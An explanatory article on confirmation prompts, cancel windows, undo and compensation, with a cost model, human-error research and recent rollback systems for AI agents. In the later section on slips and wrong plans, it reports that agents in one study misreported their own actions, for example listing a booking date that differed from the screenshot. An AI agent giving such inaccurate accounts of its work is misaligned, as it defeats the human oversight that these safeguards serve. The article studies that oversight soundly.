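# Undo windows, delayed execution and cancellable actions in place of up-front confirmation

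## Asking first, and the alternatives

Computer programs sometimes take actions that people regret, such as deleting files, sending messages, moving money, unlocking doors or switching on heaters. The usual safeguard is for the program to describe what it is about to do and wait for approval. Alternatively, it can announce an action and delay it for a few seconds so that someone can cancel, act immediately and offer to undo the action, or act and simply report what it did. These alternatives spare people many questions, but they also postpone the human decision, so they work only if people can still prevent or reverse the harm by then.

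Take one command, "send this email", and suppose the sender has picked the wrong Anna from the address book.

Under *up-front confirmation*, a person must answer a question before the action runs. For example, a box appears with the question "Send to Anna Berg?", and the email is not sent until the sender clicks yes. Under *delayed execution*, the program holds the email for a set time, called the *cancel window*, and then sends it unless someone cancels. If someone cancels within the window, the email is never sent.

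A third program sends the email at once and gives the sender a button to pull it back. This is a *reversal*, a command that returns a system to its earlier state. The button works for a limited *undo window*, the time after an action has run (or appears to have run) in which the system offers to take it back. The last option is *post-hoc notification*, in which the program carries out the action, then tells the sender about it and does nothing more. The sender can still try *compensation*, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. Here that is a second email asking Anna Berg to delete the first, though she may well read the first one before deciding.

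### The order of events

All four patterns involve the same events. A person gives a command, a notice appears on a screen, and the action executes. The person realises the command was a mistake and tries to cancel. There is also a *point of no return*, after which no command can restore the earlier state. The patterns differ in the order of these events and in what happens if the person does nothing.

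| Pattern | Order of events for the email | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front confirmation | command, question, answer, sending | the email stays unsent |
| Delayed execution | command, notice, wait, sending | the email goes |
| Undo after the fact | command, sending, notice, chance to pull it back | the email stays delivered |
| Post-hoc notification | command, sending, notice | the email stays delivered |

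The last column matters because the sender may not be there to respond. Up-front confirmation protects a sender who has gone to make coffee, since nothing is sent without a response. The other three methods don't, because the message goes out unless the sender stops it.

An undo window protects a user only if it is long enough for them to realise that the action was a mistake (the *detection time*) and then find and press the button. If a sender takes four seconds to notice that a message is addressed to the wrong Anna and two more to press the button, a five-second window is too short but a ten-second window is long enough. If another person or a program gave the command, the user can't start looking for a mistake until they are notified, so a late notice leaves less time to undo the action.

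A successful reversal can still leave some harm, called *residual harm*. If Anna Berg saw the first line of the email on her phone before it vanished, the mailbox is back in its earlier state, but she still knows what she read. Cancelling an action during its countdown leaves no residual harm, because the action never ran.

### "Undo send" is a countdown

The best-known undo button for email belongs, by this reckoning, in the second row of the table. Google (2009) introduced "Undo Send" as an experimental option in Gmail, with an "Undo" link beside the confirmation that a message had gone. Google said the feature "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Gmail instead held the message for five seconds before sending it, even if the sender closed the browser. The button has changed little since. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, gives five seconds as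 the default, with longer settings of 10, 20 and 30. Gmail displays "Message sent" while Google is still holding the message. The option's name in the settings menu, given in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* as "Send cancellation period", is more accurate.

*Always Provide an Undo*, part of the guidelines for the desktop operating system elementary, advises developers to show the result of an action as soon as the user asks for it, but to wait before performing it. If the user closes the window during that wait, the action should go ahead.

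Other email services have let users take back delivered messages, within limits. VentureBeat's *Immediately regret that decision unsend it in Gmail* describes AOL's "Unsend", which could take back a message that had reached another AOL member if the recipient had not yet read it. This was possible because AOL ran both mailboxes. Microsoft Outlook's "Recall" button also works only in particular circumstances, Silicon UK noted when Gmail's version appeared. Gmail's cutoff comes earlier than AOL's, when the message leaves, and the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* help page offers no other way to get a message back once the cancel window has closed.

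Restoring a deleted file from the trash is a true reversal as well. The file really did move, and a second command moves it back, perhaps weeks later. (A program can also fake this one, by hiding the file at once and deleting it a minute later.)

Whether an action is delayed or reversed makes no difference to someone who clicks "Undo" in time, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to copy the design for another kind of action. A designer can put a countdown before nearly any action, because the action only has to be able to wait, but can offer a reversal only if a way to undo the action already exists.

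Gmail chose five seconds on the "theory", according to its announcement, that this would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. That is plausible for slips, such as a missing attachment or the wrong recipient, which people often notice as soon as they press send. It is much less plausible for errors of judgement, because a drunk or angry sender is unlikely to reconsider within even thirty seconds. A reader commenting on an article about undo in the web design magazine A List Apart wanted mail programs to ask whether the sender would rather wait until tomorrow, when sober or less angry.

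### A scale from 1978

Engineers had sorted most of these options decades before Gmail. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, and they drew up a ten-step scale running from full human control to full computer control. Most people now meet it in a wording from 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, then fewer options, then a single suggestion. The next three are the ones that matter here:

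- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, and then must inform the human.

The last three levels involve the human less and less. At level 8 the computer informs the human only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human entirely.

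On this scale, up-front confirmation is level 5, delayed execution is level 6 and post-hoc notification is level 7. Undo has no level of its own. The nearest is level 7, since the computer acts and then informs the person, but someone with a working undo button is in a far better position than someone who only gets a notice. The scale covers who decides before the action and who hears about it afterwards, but not what anyone can still do about it.

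Shneiderman objects more broadly that a single scale from human to computer implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He prefers two separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. Undo is a decent example, although he does not argue from it, because the program does more on its own and the person loses little control as long as the reversal works. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

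The scale is still used. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used it to sort data-analysis tools in which a person and a program share the work, and found only five of the ten levels in use. One of those tools proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. Despite the time limit, the review counts this as acting on approval, because the program makes the change when the user clicks "accept". At level 6, the program would make the change when the time ran out unless the user vetoed it.

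### The case against asking

Asking first is the only one of the four patterns that protects a person who does nothing, but it fails when people answer without thinking. The interface designer Aza Raskin made the best-known version of this argument in 2007, in the A List Apart article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argued that people cannot help forming habits. After someone has clicked "Okay" on the same box a few hundred times, closing the document and clicking "Okay" become a single action, so they click before they notice that this time the answer should be no. This decline in attention to a prompt that appears often and rarely matters is usually called *habituation*.

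Raskin then considered the obvious ways to improve the warning. He argued that a louder one only makes people want to get rid of it faster. Another option is a warning that nobody can dismiss by habit, such as the one in the game *Guild Wars*, which required players to type a character's name before deleting the character. Raskin objected that players concentrate on spelling the name and don't think about whether to delete the character, and that such a check is annoying and slow. He concluded that software should drop the warning, let people make the mistake, and give them their work back afterwards.

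In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, David Platt, a columnist for Microsoft developers, called confirmation "evil". He asked whether any reader had ever been saved by clicking "No", and said he had never seen it happen.

Neither man offered measurements. They rely on their own experience and the reader's, which is worth something, since nearly everyone has clicked through a confirmation box and regretted it. UXmatters' *Are You Sure Versus Undo Design and Technology* (2020) gives a similar account from a designer who kept trying to make confirmation work. He put the question in the list row the user wanted to remove, and ignored any second tap within a tenth of a second so that a double tap could not answer it. People liked it in tests. But some users still deleted things by accident, others failed to finish deleting things they wanted gone, and he moved to undo.

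### What a rare question might do

The habit argument doesn't establish how people treat confirmation boxes they rarely see, and both critics come close to saying so. Platt blamed overuse, because people who see false alarms all day ignore the real one. This supports using fewer boxes but doesn't show whether people would ignore one they see twice a year. Raskin conceded that annoyance and slowness hardly count against the *Guild Wars* check, because players seldom delete a character. His remaining objection, that typing the name draws attention away from the decision, would apply to rare prompts too, but he didn't test it.

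The wording of the question probably matters as well. "Are you sure?" gives people no new information, so they have no reason to reconsider. "Send the salary file to Anna Berg, outside the company?" shows the mistake to the only person who can recognise it. People may still read a question that appears rarely and names the specific action, and when the action can't be undone, that question may be the only protection available. One reader who commented on Raskin's article had just deleted a phone contact by scrolling one item too far, with no warning and no undo, and sensibly argued that a warning is better than nothing.

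Undo has weaknesses too. Raskin said he had deleted the wrong event from Google Calendar and then didn't know which event it was, so an undo button is only useful if the person first gets a clear notice. Commenters pointed out that in shared documents, one person's undo can conflict with what someone else has typed since. Undo also takes more work to build. Raskin called warnings the path of least resistance for programmers, and when Willison (2007) linked to the article in *17th July 2007*, he first wondered whether Django, a toolkit for building websites, could make undo easier to implement.

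Raskin was also writing only about people throwing away their own work, which is in a computer's memory, so the computer can keep a copy. Applying "never use a warning" to other kinds of loss requires a separate argument, which he did not make.

### Why agents bring the question back

For years this was a matter of taste among interface designers. AI *agents*, systems that carry out actions through software tools or devices, have made it pressing again, mostly because they take so many actions. A person sending email makes one decision per message, but a single instruction to an agent may set off hundreds of commands. If reading and answering each prompt takes ten seconds, approving three hundred commands takes fifty minutes, and the person might as well have done the job by hand. Frequent prompts, nearly all of them harmless, are also close to ideal conditions for habituation. Anthropic's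 coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, and users accept 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Agents also make the alternatives harder to use. The sender who picked the wrong Anna knew which Anna they meant and needed only a moment to notice the mistake. Someone supervising an agent did not choose the individual command and may not know what the correct one was. They therefore take longer to notice a mistake, perhaps much longer than five seconds, so a cancel window that suits a human slip may be far too short for an agent's mistake.

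Some agents now control physical equipment. A timer can delay an "unlock the front door" command as easily as it delays an email. Once the door is unlocked, a second command can lock it again, but that does nothing about anyone who has already walked in. Undo is reassuring for email and files largely because the computer controls what changed. Can a user still stop an action when it is physical?

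## When a chance to cancel should beat a question

A question fails when people click yes without reading it, and a countdown fails when nobody is looking or the person looking sees nothing wrong. A small cost model helps to show which failure is worse in a given case. The model is this reference's own illustration, and all but one of its numbers are hypothetical. The general approach is older. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Eric Horvitz, who proposed weighing expected costs and benefits to decide whether a program should start a service.

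### The model

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that a command is wrong | 0.01 |
| L | loss if a wrong command runs | 1,000 |
| q | share of wrong commands that a question catches | 0.136 |
| k | cost of asking | left open |
| d | cost of waiting | left open |
| r | chance that the notice reaches someone able to act | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| F(w) | chance that this person recognises the mistake within a window of length w, in time to cancel | 0.5 |

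Suppose the program asks first. It incurs the cost k on every command. A command is wrong with probability p, the person approves a share 1 − q of the wrong ones, and each of those costs L. The average cost per command is therefore

k + p(1 − q)L.

Now suppose the program announces the command and waits. It incurs d every time. Someone stops a wrong command only if the notice reaches them and they recognise the mistake in time, which happens with probability rF(w). The average cost is

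d + p(1 − rF(w))L.

The cancel window is cheaper when the second expression is smaller than the first. Subtracting pL from both sides and dividing by pL gives the condition

rF(w) > q + (d − k)/(pL).

If asking and waiting burden the user equally, the last term is zero, and the better design is the one that stops more wrong commands. If waiting is the greater burden, the window has to stop enough extra mistakes to make up for it. When pL is very large, the last term is close to zero, so the annoyance of prompts and delays hardly matters.

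In the example, p times L is 10, the average loss per command with no safeguard. The value of q comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking leaves an expected loss of 8.64. A window with r = 0.9 and F = 0.5 leaves 5.5, but if r drops to 0.1 because nobody is looking, it leaves 9.5, barely better than no safeguard. These figures exclude k and d. If k and d are equal and F stays at 0.5, the window is better than asking as long as the notice reaches someone more than about 27% of the time.

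The model also shows when to leave out both the question and the window. Asking reduces the expected loss by 1.36, so a question isn't worth asking if the time and irritation it causes outweigh that reduction. The window is worth up to 4.5 when someone is watching, but only 0.5 when r is 0.1.

A designer could use both a question and a cancel window. If the two safeguards failed independently, a question followed by a window with r = 0.9 would leave 4.75. However, someone who has just clicked yes is probably less likely than a fresh reader to spot the mistake during the countdown.

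Much depends on r, and giving users a way to interrupt does little to improve it. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use commercial AI agents, and six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Users who looked away missed errors. A question still protects an absent user, so the expected loss from wrong commands stays at 8.64. But k grows with the length of the absence, because the 99 good commands in every hundred also have to wait. That delay isn't worthwhile if a wrong command would do little harm, but if the harm would be very large, protecting an absent user may be the main reason to ask.

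### How much a question catches

Other questions do better than 13.6%. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran a randomised trial with 4,028 hospital staff who ordered drugs, tests and other care on a computer, sometimes in the wrong patient's record. One group had to click once to verify the patient's displayed name, gender and age. Another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. A third group got neither check.

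The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and re-entering the details reduced them by 40%. Because these errors are rare, each percentage is close to the value of q for that check. With q at 0.40, the expected loss in the example is 6.0 with asking and 5.5 with the attended window, so a fairly small difference between k and d would decide whether the window is still the better choice.

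The trial counted only orders that someone placed, retracted within minutes and then placed for another patient, so it missed every error that nobody noticed. It is still a useful test of something close to Raskin's objection to the *Guild Wars* check, that typing a name distracts people from the decision. Typing helped in the hospital, and a likely reason is that initials, gender and age are the details that differ between the right patient and the wrong one.

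The model treats q as fixed, but q probably rises when questions are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The 39% suggests that people read some questions properly, but it is not an estimate of q, because they also reject harmless plans they dislike.

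A program that asks 300 questions a day could therefore gain twice by replacing 290 of them with cancel windows, since people might pay more attention to the remaining ten. The model includes neither this second gain nor the corresponding loss, which is that people who get used to questions would presumably get used to countdowns too. If 290 notices a day turn out to be harmless, r and F will probably fall as well.

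### Slips and wrong plans

The size of F depends on the kind of error the person made. James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* distinguishes errors by what the person intended. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a *slip*, because the intention was right and the action went wrong. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a *lapse*. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that it needs adjusting, has made what Reason calls a *mistake*. This section uses the term "wrong plan" instead, because "mistake" also has an everyday sense.

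Someone who makes a slip has all the information needed to notice it, because what they did conflicts with what they meant to do. Carrying out a wrong plan creates no such conflict. *The Management of Human Errors in User-Centered Design* (Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues, 1996) makes this point against older design advice, which assumed that people find errors by comparing their actions with their expectations. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a research review, concluded that people generally detect slips more quickly and easily than wrong plans. People can notice a slip from the action itself or from its result, but a wrong plan only from its result.

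A cancel window is less useful for errors that people notice only from the result, because there is no result yet during the countdown. A sender who chose the wrong Anna can see her name on the screen and recognise the slip, but a junior doctor who meant to prescribe the wrong dose can look at the prescription for the full ten seconds and see the dose they intended.

People often notice even everyday errors from their results. Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) drew on diaries in which people recorded nearly 600 slips and mistakes and how they noticed them. Alexander's *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998) reports that the 75 diarists noticed 39.5% of their errors from the outcome and only 11.2% from the action itself. Another person pointed out 15.6%, and in 7.6% of cases something physically stopped them, as when a wrong key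 won't turn. Most of the rest were lapses, which people later remembered. A diary can't include errors that its owner never noticed, so the share of undetected errors is unknown.

A 1987 laboratory experiment by Antonio Rizzo and colleagues, which Alexander also summarises, compared how people notice different kinds of error. Sixteen people thought aloud while they solved problems with a database. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. In the first of two versions of the task, they noticed 72% of their slips and lapses suddenly, without first puzzling over a strange result. They noticed only 15% of wrong plans that came from a lack of knowledge in this way, and 57% after a strange result made them suspicious. They never noticed 16% of the slips and lapses and 18% of these wrong plans. In the second version, those shares were 5% and 32%.

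People do discover many of their wrong plans, but usually after they notice something odd has happened. An undo window lets them see the result of an action and become suspicious, while a cancel window can do this only if the designer can show a convincing preview.

### How long people take

These experiments give shares, not times. Hospital records come closer to measuring F because they log when a clinician places an order and when the same clinician cancels it. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) counted orders that clinicians cancelled within half an hour and quickly replaced with the same order at a different frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. Clinicians cancelled 47% of these 13,186 orders within five minutes, 65% within ten and 78% within fifteen. The researchers phoned clinicians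 about a sample of the orders and found that about 86% were genuine errors of this type.

The true values of F are lower, because the count leaves out errors that people noticed after half an hour or never noticed. The data also can't show how many people noticed within the first thirty seconds. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) covers another hospital study, in which the median time between a medication order and its cancellation was about 23 minutes, much longer than Gmail's maximum cancel window of thirty seconds.

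The mix of errors can change the model's result. Suppose people recognise 80% of slips within ten seconds but only 5% of wrong plans. If four in five wrong commands are slips, F is 0.65, and a window with r = 0.9 leaves an expected loss of 4.15. If only one in five is a slip, F drops to 0.2 and the loss rises to 8.2, only slightly below the 8.64 from asking.

A confirmation question has much the same trouble with wrong plans as a chance to cancel, because the junior doctor who believes the dose is right will confirm it. But the doctor can leave a question open while looking something up or asking a colleague, whereas a countdown runs out. Neither design helps with a forgotten action, because there is no command to confirm or cancel.

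Agents can also misreport what they did, which was the most common error that Zhou and colleagues saw. In a travel booking, for instance, the agent listed clicking July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. If a countdown notice repeated the agent's description, it would show the correct date and even an attentive user would let the command run, so the notice has to be based on the actual contents of the form.

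### Undo and the timing of harm

With undo, the loss depends on how quickly someone reverses the action. Let H(t) be the harm if the reversal comes t minutes after the action, and let L be the harm if it never comes. The average loss is then p times the average of H(t), plus the cost of the undo feature. The waiting term d drops out because the action runs immediately. The key factor is how H changes with t.

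Undo can't reduce harm that happens all at once. If a voice assistant reads a private message aloud to a full room, H equals L from the first moment, so the expected loss is 10, the same as with no safeguard. Only a question or a cancel window can help, because both come before the harm.

Other harm *grows with time*. Suppose a shop puts the wrong price on its website and loses 10 a minute, up to a limit of 1,000. If the notice reaches the owner nine times in ten, and the owner then always corrects the price after five minutes, the loss is 50 in those cases and 1,000 in the rest. The average is 145 per wrong price, or 1.45 per command when one command in a hundred is wrong. Undo easily beats both the question and the cancel window here, because the owner has time to notice the error while the loss is still small. If the notice reaches the owner only one time in ten, the expected loss rises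 to 9.05 per command, so undo limits the loss only when someone is likely to use it.

Errors early in an agent's task often behave this way, because later steps build on them. Zhou and colleagues modelled the time spent checking and correcting an agent's work. In their model, a user who finds an error goes back to the last step they verified, inspects the following steps one by one, corrects the first bad one, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. Checking less often saves time when the agent makes no mistakes, but each error then takes longer to fix. The researchers' algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints that minimise expected total time.

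In a test of the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent, checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. So when harm grows, an occasional question can be better than leaving everything to a final review. But the model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step it got wrong, so it doesn't account for steps whose effects remain.

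Harm can also *jump at a threshold*. A wrong hospital order does the patient no harm until a nurse gives the drug. The orders that Spector and colleagues counted were near misses, which clinicians corrected before they reached the patient. If the threshold comes at time τ, the expected loss with undo is p(1 − rF(τ))L. This is the cancel-window formula with τ in place of w and without the term for waiting. But outside events set the length of this window, and the person usually doesn't know how long it is. The recipient of an email may open it in ten seconds or the next morning.

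Designers can sometimes move the threshold. A pharmacy that waited fifteen minutes instead of five before sending out a drug would give doctors longer to cancel, but patients who needed the drug urgently would suffer from the delay. Physical devices can follow any of the three patterns. An unlocked door, for example, may do no harm until someone walks through it.

Real actions often combine the patterns. H also includes the harm that remains after an undo, such as harm from whatever Anna Berg read. If that harm is large, even an undo button that always works can be a poor substitute for a cancel window.

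### Who gets the notice

In the model, r is the chance that the notice reaches "someone able to act", and who that is depends on the error. For slips it is usually the person who gave the command, because nobody else knows what they meant. *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf et al., 1994) studied people using computers at work and in the laboratory, and found that half of all errors could be detected only by the users themselves. The computer helped with at most 22%.

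An outsider may be more likely to notice a wrong plan than the person who made it. Blavier and colleagues describe research from 1984 in which operators easily noticed their own slips but needed someone with a fresh view to notice a wrong diagnosis. Alexander found a similar pattern in reports of aviation incidents, where lapses and wrong plans mostly came to light because air traffic control stepped in. The reports contain few slips, probably because pilots usually correct those before there is an incident to report. Garrod and colleagues recount that hospital nurses sometimes catch a bad order because it doesn't fit the patient's condition. A second recipient could therefore raise F considerably, provided they have the authority to cancel.

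But people can be less careful when they know someone else will check their work. One clinician in the research that Garrod and colleagues reviewed described relying on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders. The model holds p constant, but a long cancel window might raise it.

The person who gets the notice may also not be the person harmed. A doctor has to answer the questions and wait through the countdowns, while the patient bears most of L. If the doctor chose the safeguards and counted only a tenth of the patient's loss, a question in the example would seem worth asking only if its cost were below 0.136, although the full loss justifies a cost of up to 1.36. Similarly, when a homeowner unlocks a door for a stranger while a tenant is asleep inside, the homeowner gets the countdown, and the tenant, who has the most to lose, may not know there is anything to cancel.

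## How software holds, reverses or compensates for an action

A notice that reaches the right person in time is useless if the program can no longer cancel, reverse or compensate for the action. Programmers have a few standard techniques for preserving that ability, most of them older than Gmail, and researchers have recently been rebuilding them for AI agents. Each technique depends on saving the right information before the action runs.

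### What a program has to save first

The simplest technique is to delay the action. The program keeps an *outbox*, a list of actions it has prepared but not yet carried out. For an email, it saves the full text, the recipients, the condition for sending (usually a time) and a status such as "waiting", "sent" or "cancelled". To cancel the email, the program changes the status before the condition is met. It doesn't need a copy of the old state because nothing has changed yet.

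The status can still be wrong if the program crashes after handing over the message but before marking it "sent". When the program restarts, it can't determine whether to send the message again. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label on the request that lets the receiving service detect a repeat and ignore it.

*Soft deletion* hides a file without erasing it. The program marks the file as deleted and records its old location, and often a date after which a cleanup job may permanently erase the contents. Every other part of the software has to treat marked files as deleted, or they will still appear in search results.

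Text editors and spreadsheets mostly use *inverse commands*. The program keeps a history of the user's commands and saves whatever it would need to reverse each one. To undo "change cell B2 from 40 to 50", it must have saved the 40. The program works backwards through the history because later commands may depend on earlier ones. Programmers need to write an inverse for every command, which is a lot of work. An article in Salon (2000) estimated that undo makes a program at least three times as complex, and named sending email as something that no inverse command can undo.

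A *snapshot* saves everything at one moment. Modern file systems do this efficiently by keeping old versions of only the pieces that later change. Restoring a snapshot doesn't require knowing what went wrong, so it works even when the software itself malfunctioned. But it also erases all the good work done since the snapshot.

A travel program can't undo a flight booking by restoring a snapshot of the airline's database, because it can't take one. For long jobs of this kind, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the *saga* in 1987. A saga pairs each step with a compensating action. If the program books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It has to record each compensating action and the details that action will need, some of which, such as the booking number, exist only after the step has run. Until the cancellations go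 through, the hotel and the airline treat the bookings as real, and either may charge a fee.

### An email server that could go back in time

Undo becomes much harder once someone outside the system has seen the result. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addressed this problem early with an email server whose administrators could undo their own mistakes. If an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the server discards good mail for six hours, restoring last night's backup brings back the old filter but loses everything that arrived since.

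Their answer had three steps. In *rewind*, the administrator restores the whole server from a snapshot taken before the error. In *repair*, they fix the filter or anything else that needs fixing. In *replay*, the server repeats everything its users and outside senders asked for since the snapshot, with the filter now working.

A separate program sat in front of the server and logged each request as one of 13 "verbs" so that it could be replayed. The log recorded what the user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the faulty server did. Messages also needed permanent names, because email servers often identify a message by its position in a folder, which can change.

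Replay can produce results that differ from what users originally saw. For example, a corrected filter might remove a message that someone read yesterday. Brown and Patterson decided that a difference mattered only if a user had seen the earlier version, so their system logged a digital fingerprint of what the server had shown. If a message had since changed or vanished, the server left an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user had deleted a message after reading it, and replay had changed it, the server could cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

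Outside senders were harder to handle. A sender whose email bounces may phone instead, or write to someone else, and a late delivery could then cause confusion. The server therefore sent an immediate notice that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying, and delayed the final rejection, typically for four hours. An administrator who fixed the fault within that time could still get the email delivered. After the final rejection, the server never delivered the email, even in replay.

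The system's overhead was tolerable with 10,000 simulated users. It added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical sessions, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logs. Replay was slow. It handled 8.8 requests a second, while new requests arrived at up to 6.7 a second, so repeating half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes.

Those figures don't measure whether users would tolerate the apologetic notes. Brown and Patterson believed they would, because people already accepted mail filters that replaced a suspected virus or spam message with an explanation. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the tool with human participants and reported both benefits and behaviour that needed improvement. Brown and Patterson chose not to attempt unsending email on the internet, which they called the most challenging problem for ordinary users.

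### Checking an agent's work afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes what appears to be the first full case for letting AI agents act first and having people check the results. It argues that code and commands are hard to judge before they run, and that their outcomes are often much easier to judge. This fits the research on human error, in which people noticed wrong plans mostly from their results.

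Someone who checks an agent's actions afterwards needs a way to reverse them, so the researchers proposed a runtime (software that carries out the agent's actions) with an undo for each action where possible. The options depend on how much access the runtime has. If it fully controls a database, it can keep old versions of everything. In Gmail, it can use only the controls Google offers, but it could save a copy of an email before deleting the original. Because old versions take up space, the researchers suggested grouping related actions and saving the state once per group. Users could also require that a task either finish completely or change nothing.

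One proposal for actions that can't be undone is "damage confinement", which limits what the agent may do in the first place. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or might let it order pizza, accepting that one could go to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank account. The user still has to decide before the agent acts, but only once for a whole class of actions.

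One of their examples of undo is deleting a message that the agent posted in Slack, a workplace chat program. This undoes less than restoring a file does, because colleagues may have already read the message.

### Holding effects back

By 2026 several research groups had built fuller systems. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and holds back as much as it can. When the agent edits a file, the change goes into a *shadow* copy. The agent sees the change if it reads the file again, but the real folder stays as it was. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, the request goes into an outbox. Each entry has the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, the agent's authority to send it, an idempotency key and a status.

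Cordon checks the whole task against a set of rules before anything becomes final. It then either *commits*, copying the shadow edits into the real folder and releasing the messages, or *aborts*, discarding both. If a rule requires a person's approval, the action waits for it. Unlike Gmail's outbox, which releases a message when time runs out, Cordon's releases it when a check passes, so a message doesn't go out merely because nobody cancelled it in time.

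Checking the task as a whole catches problems that nobody would see in a single step. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, then posts a summary of the log to Slack. Reading logs and telling colleagues about an outage are both normal. The leak is noticeable only when someone looks at the steps together, which a person answering one permission prompt at a time is unlikely to do.

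In tests on 45 tasks with a built-in risk, Cordon stopped the harmful action every time. With no protection, the action went through in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 too late and missed 26. I would not expect a perfect score on other tasks, because these were built around the kinds of cross-step risk that Cordon looks for.

In 15 trials with scripted failures, aborting in Cordon discarded the bad changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two ordinary restore commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 stray differences and never allowed the task to continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed in the other three because Git had not restored file permissions.

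When a reviewer approved everything, the 45 tasks produced an average of one approval request each, and the mean task time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds. Answering one question about a finished bundle of actions is much less work than answering one before every command, and people may give it more attention.

### Acting at once and recording the way back

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lets the agent act immediately and saves what is needed to reverse the action. It takes snapshots of files and running programs on the agent's own machine. For an outside database, it intercepts each command and turns it into three that succeed or fail together. The first saves the rows about to change, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it affected. To roll back, Planarian works through these records in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting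 added rows, and then restores the local snapshot.

Planarian blocks any command for which it cannot find a way to compensate. This rule is sensible but severe. The prototype can compensate only for database commands, so an agent under this rule could not send an email.

The protection added only 3% to the duration of 50 database tasks and 1% to nine system administration tasks, where saving a full copy after each step added 20%. The researchers measured this by replaying recorded commands, so they did not test whether anyone would notice an error in time to roll back. The design also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague has since corrected a row that the agent changed, restoring the old value could erase the correction.

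Some systems combine the two approaches. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues) delays the effects that can wait and compensates for those that have already gone out. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a recovery log to existing agents. According to the software company WSO2, when a step fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative, and only then runs compensations in reverse order. It can take each compensation from a settings file or a tool's description, or ask a language model for one. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found their method at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both time and text processed, than leaving recovery to a language model.

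Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it or recovering from errors, and it calls rollback the rarest capability. Because the 435 works include benchmarks and background theory, the survey measures research attention rather than how many products offer undo.

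### One task, step by step

Suppose a shop asks an agent to change the price of a lamp in a file, create a ticket asking the warehouse to print new labels, and email the shop's managers with the ticket number. The agent misreads the new price, 91, as 19. A system that combines shadow copies, compensations and an outbox would handle the task like this:

| Step | What the system saves | If someone spots the error before the email leaves | If someone spots it an hour after the email leaves |
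|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the price file | the original file, with the edit in a shadow copy | discard the shadow copy | restore the original, after checking for newer edits |
| Create the ticket | the ticket's text and number, and the compensation "close with a note" | close the ticket with a note | close the ticket and ask for any new labels back |
| Email the managers | the complete email, in the outbox | cancel the email | send a correction |

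The email has to quote the ticket's number, which the warehouse's software assigns only once the ticket exists. The system therefore can't hold the ticket in the outbox with the email. It has to create the ticket immediately and rely on compensation if the user cancels. Because of dependencies like this, holding effects back is rarely enough for a whole task.

If someone spots the error before the email goes out, the system cancels the email, closes the ticket and discards the edit. The managers never hear about the error, although someone in the warehouse may have received a notification. If someone spots it an hour later, the shop has already committed the wrong price, the managers have read it, and a customer may have bought a lamp for 19. The system can still restore the file, but it can only compensate for the other effects.

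The order of the steps also matters. If the agent emails the managers last, people have the most time to catch the error before the step that is hardest to reverse.

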